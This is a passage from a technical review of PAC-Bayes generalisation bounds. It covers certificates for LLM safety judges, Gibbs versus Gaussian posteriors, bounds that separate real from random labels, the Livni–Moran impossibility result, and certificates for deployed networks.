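The short descriptions also make the judges less accurate. With ordinary LoRA, the same judge had a test error of 9.7% on Egida and 14.1% on BeaverTails. Choosing the version with the lowest certificate can raise the error further. For the smaller Llama Guard judge on Egida, the version chosen this way had a test error of 20.4%, compared with 16.8% for the version chosen by performance on held-out data.

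Lamb and colleagues also compared their certificates with bounds from held-out data. On the two smallest datasets, the held-out bound became tighter than the certificate once they set aside about 10% of the training examples, and on Aegis 1% was enough. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other. PAC-Bayes certificates are therefore most useful when labelled examples are so scarce that setting aside a tenth of them would noticeably hurt training.

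### What a simple q loses

The Gibbs posterior minimises the linear PAC-Bayes bounds, but most studies use independent Gaussians instead. Ujváry measured the difference on small networks by sampling from the Gibbs posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The experiments used β = n and a log-loss capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rescaling made each data point count about a ninth as much as under ordinary Bayes.

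The hard part is computing the KL divergence, since samples alone do not reveal the constant Z. Let g_b be the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature b. The rate of change of −ln Z with b is the average training loss under g_b, so

KL(g_β‖p) = ∫₀^β (E_{g_b}[L_D] − E_{g_β}[L_D]) db.

The KL divergence is therefore the area between the curve of average training loss and its final level. One can estimate it by sampling at several inverse temperatures. The curve never rises, so using the average loss at the start of each step gives an upper limit on the divergence. In the earlier example with training losses of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, inverse-temperature steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 10 give 0.83 nats, compared with the exact 0.385. More steps would bring the estimate closer to the exact value.

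| MNIST task | Gibbs posterior, test error | Gibbs posterior, limit | Bell curves, test error | Bell curves, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, half the data | 5.6% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 16.0% |
| Two classes, all the data | 4.2% | 10.8% | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| Ten classes, half the data | 9.7% | 22.5% | 12.6% | 23.0% |
| Ten classes, all the data | 6.9% | 17.6% | 12.0% | 22.9% |

More data helped the Gibbs posterior but hardly helped the bell curves. (A second table in the dissertation gives 20.7% instead of 22.9% for the last entry.) In the last row, the better q lowers both the limit and the test error by about five percentage points, so the gap between them stays close to 11 points. By comparison, an error rate of 6.9% on 10,000 test images would give a limit of about 7.5%. For this network, a simple q explains only part of the looseness, and the rest comes from the prior and the bound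 itself.

These figures depend on the sampling, because nobody can prove that the samples represent the whole Gibbs posterior. With ten classes and half the data, the bound on the capped log-loss was lower for the bell curves (0.157) than for the Gibbs posterior (0.179). This is a sign of error in the estimates, because the exact Gibbs posterior minimises that bound. Ujváry suggests that the estimate of the KL divergence was too high. If so, the bell curves do worse relative to the Gibbs posterior than the table implies.

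### Networks that can fit random labels

Large networks can reach a low training error even when the labels are random, so a useful bound has to be low for real labels and high for random ones. The limit β/(2n) on the average gap of a Gibbs posterior does not meet this requirement, because it is the same for all labels. It also exceeds 50% once β is larger than n.

*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2025) uses the area formula to distinguish easy data from random labels. The bound is tighter when the training loss falls at a lower inverse temperature, where the data have less weight. Suppose n = 8,000 and β = 64,000. With easy data, the average training loss might drop from 0.5 to zero at an inverse temperature of 500, which gives an area of 250 nats and a kl bound of 3.2% at δ = 0.05. With random labels,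 the drop might come only at 20,000. The final training loss is the same, but the area is 10,000 nats and the bound is 71%.

Their experiments follow this pattern. They trained networks with Langevin methods on 8,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with each dataset divided into two classes. With the real MNIST labels, the training error had already fallen to 17% at β = 500. With random labels, the training error was about 10% or less at β = 64,000, but the bound correctly stayed above 50%.

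The tightest bounds in the paper are not proven guarantees. Langevin sampling only approximates the Gibbs posterior, and the theory would require step sizes of around 0.0000001 to control the error. Maurer and colleagues instead multiply the estimated information term by a correction factor, 0.19 for MNIST and 0.22 for CIFAR-10. They choose the smallest factor that keeps the bound at or above 50% for random labels. The corrected bounds were above the test error in every case they tried, but they call this "a purely experimental finding". Some uncorrected bounds were also better than guessing, but they do not account for the sampling error either.

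### An easy task that defeats the bound

Better priors and better sampling cannot always make a PAC-Bayes bound useful. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Roi Livni and Shay Moran, 2020) proves that such bounds can fail on a very easy task, labelling numbers by whether they lie above an unknown threshold. With 1,000 data points, a learner that places its threshold between the two classes has an error rate below 0.4% with 95% probability, whatever distribution the data come from.

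Learning a threshold between 0 and 1 shows the difficulty. For any prior over thresholds, some tiny interval holds at most e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the prior's weight. Suppose the true threshold and all the inputs lie in that interval, with half the inputs on each side of the threshold. A threshold outside the interval gives every input the same label, so it is wrong half the time. q makes no training errors only if all its weight is inside the interval, which makes the KL divergence at least 1,000 nats and the kl bound at least 63%. Spreading q more widely does not bring the bound below 50%. Livni and Moran prove more generally that for every prior and every learner that succeeds at this task, some source makes the bound as large as one likes.

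One reply is that in their proof they pick the source after the analyst has fixed the prior. An analyst who learns the prior from half the data would find the interval immediately. Peter Grünwald, Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou gave a more general answer in 2021, with bounds that use n pairs of data points. The prior may depend on all the pairs, but not on which member of each pair the learner trained on. Thresholds can label 2,000 points in only 2,001 ways, so a prior that gives these labellings equal probability keeps the KL divergence to at most ln 2,001, or 7.6 nats.

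The impossibility result therefore applies to priors fixed before seeing any data. It shows that a model with a vacuous bound may still generalise well, but it does not imply that the bound for any particular network must be loose.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate assumes that the training data are drawn independently from the same source as future cases. For the safety judges, Lamb and colleagues point out that changing the monitored model, its system prompt or the mix of user requests creates a new source. The old certificate then no longer applies, and computing a new one requires labelled data from the new source. A certificate can cover deliberate attacks, such as those in Egida, but only if future attacks resemble those in the sample.

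The limits for bell curves and Gibbs posteriors concern the average error of randomly drawn networks, but most people deploy one fixed network. Compression avoids this problem because its limits apply to the compressed network itself. Another solution is to compute a limit on the error of a surrogate, a second model that is easier to bound, and add a limit on how often the two models disagree. The deployed network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses this method with surrogates from PAC-Bayes training and obtains limits of 4.8% on MNIST and 28.1% on CIFAR-10. Göring and colleagues quote a limit of 17.4% from the same work for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%.

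Göring and colleagues bound the error of a ResNet-50 at 12.4% on CIFAR-10, where its test error is 4.3%, and at 44.6% on CIFAR-100, where its test error is 19.4%. Their bound uses neither a prior nor a KL divergence. They train extra networks, each without a fifth of the data. For each network, they build a classifier that gives an image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer, and they test this classifier on the omitted images. They then add limits on how often the classifier disagrees with its network and how often that network disagrees with the deployed one. Testing the extra networks directly on the omitted images would give a bound at least as low, so the nearest-neighbour step is useful for diagnosis but does not tighten the bound.

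Most of these certificates bound the error rate, which does not depend on how confident the predictions are. *Bound to Disagree* also bounds the log-loss, at 0.26 nats on MNIST and 1.42 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.30 for uniform guessing on either dataset. These bounds apply to a loss capped at 9.21 nats, which treats any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001. Even a tight bound on a proper score constrains calibration only weakly. The Brier bound of 0.138 on BeaverTails, for example, still allows an average gap of 0.37 between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.
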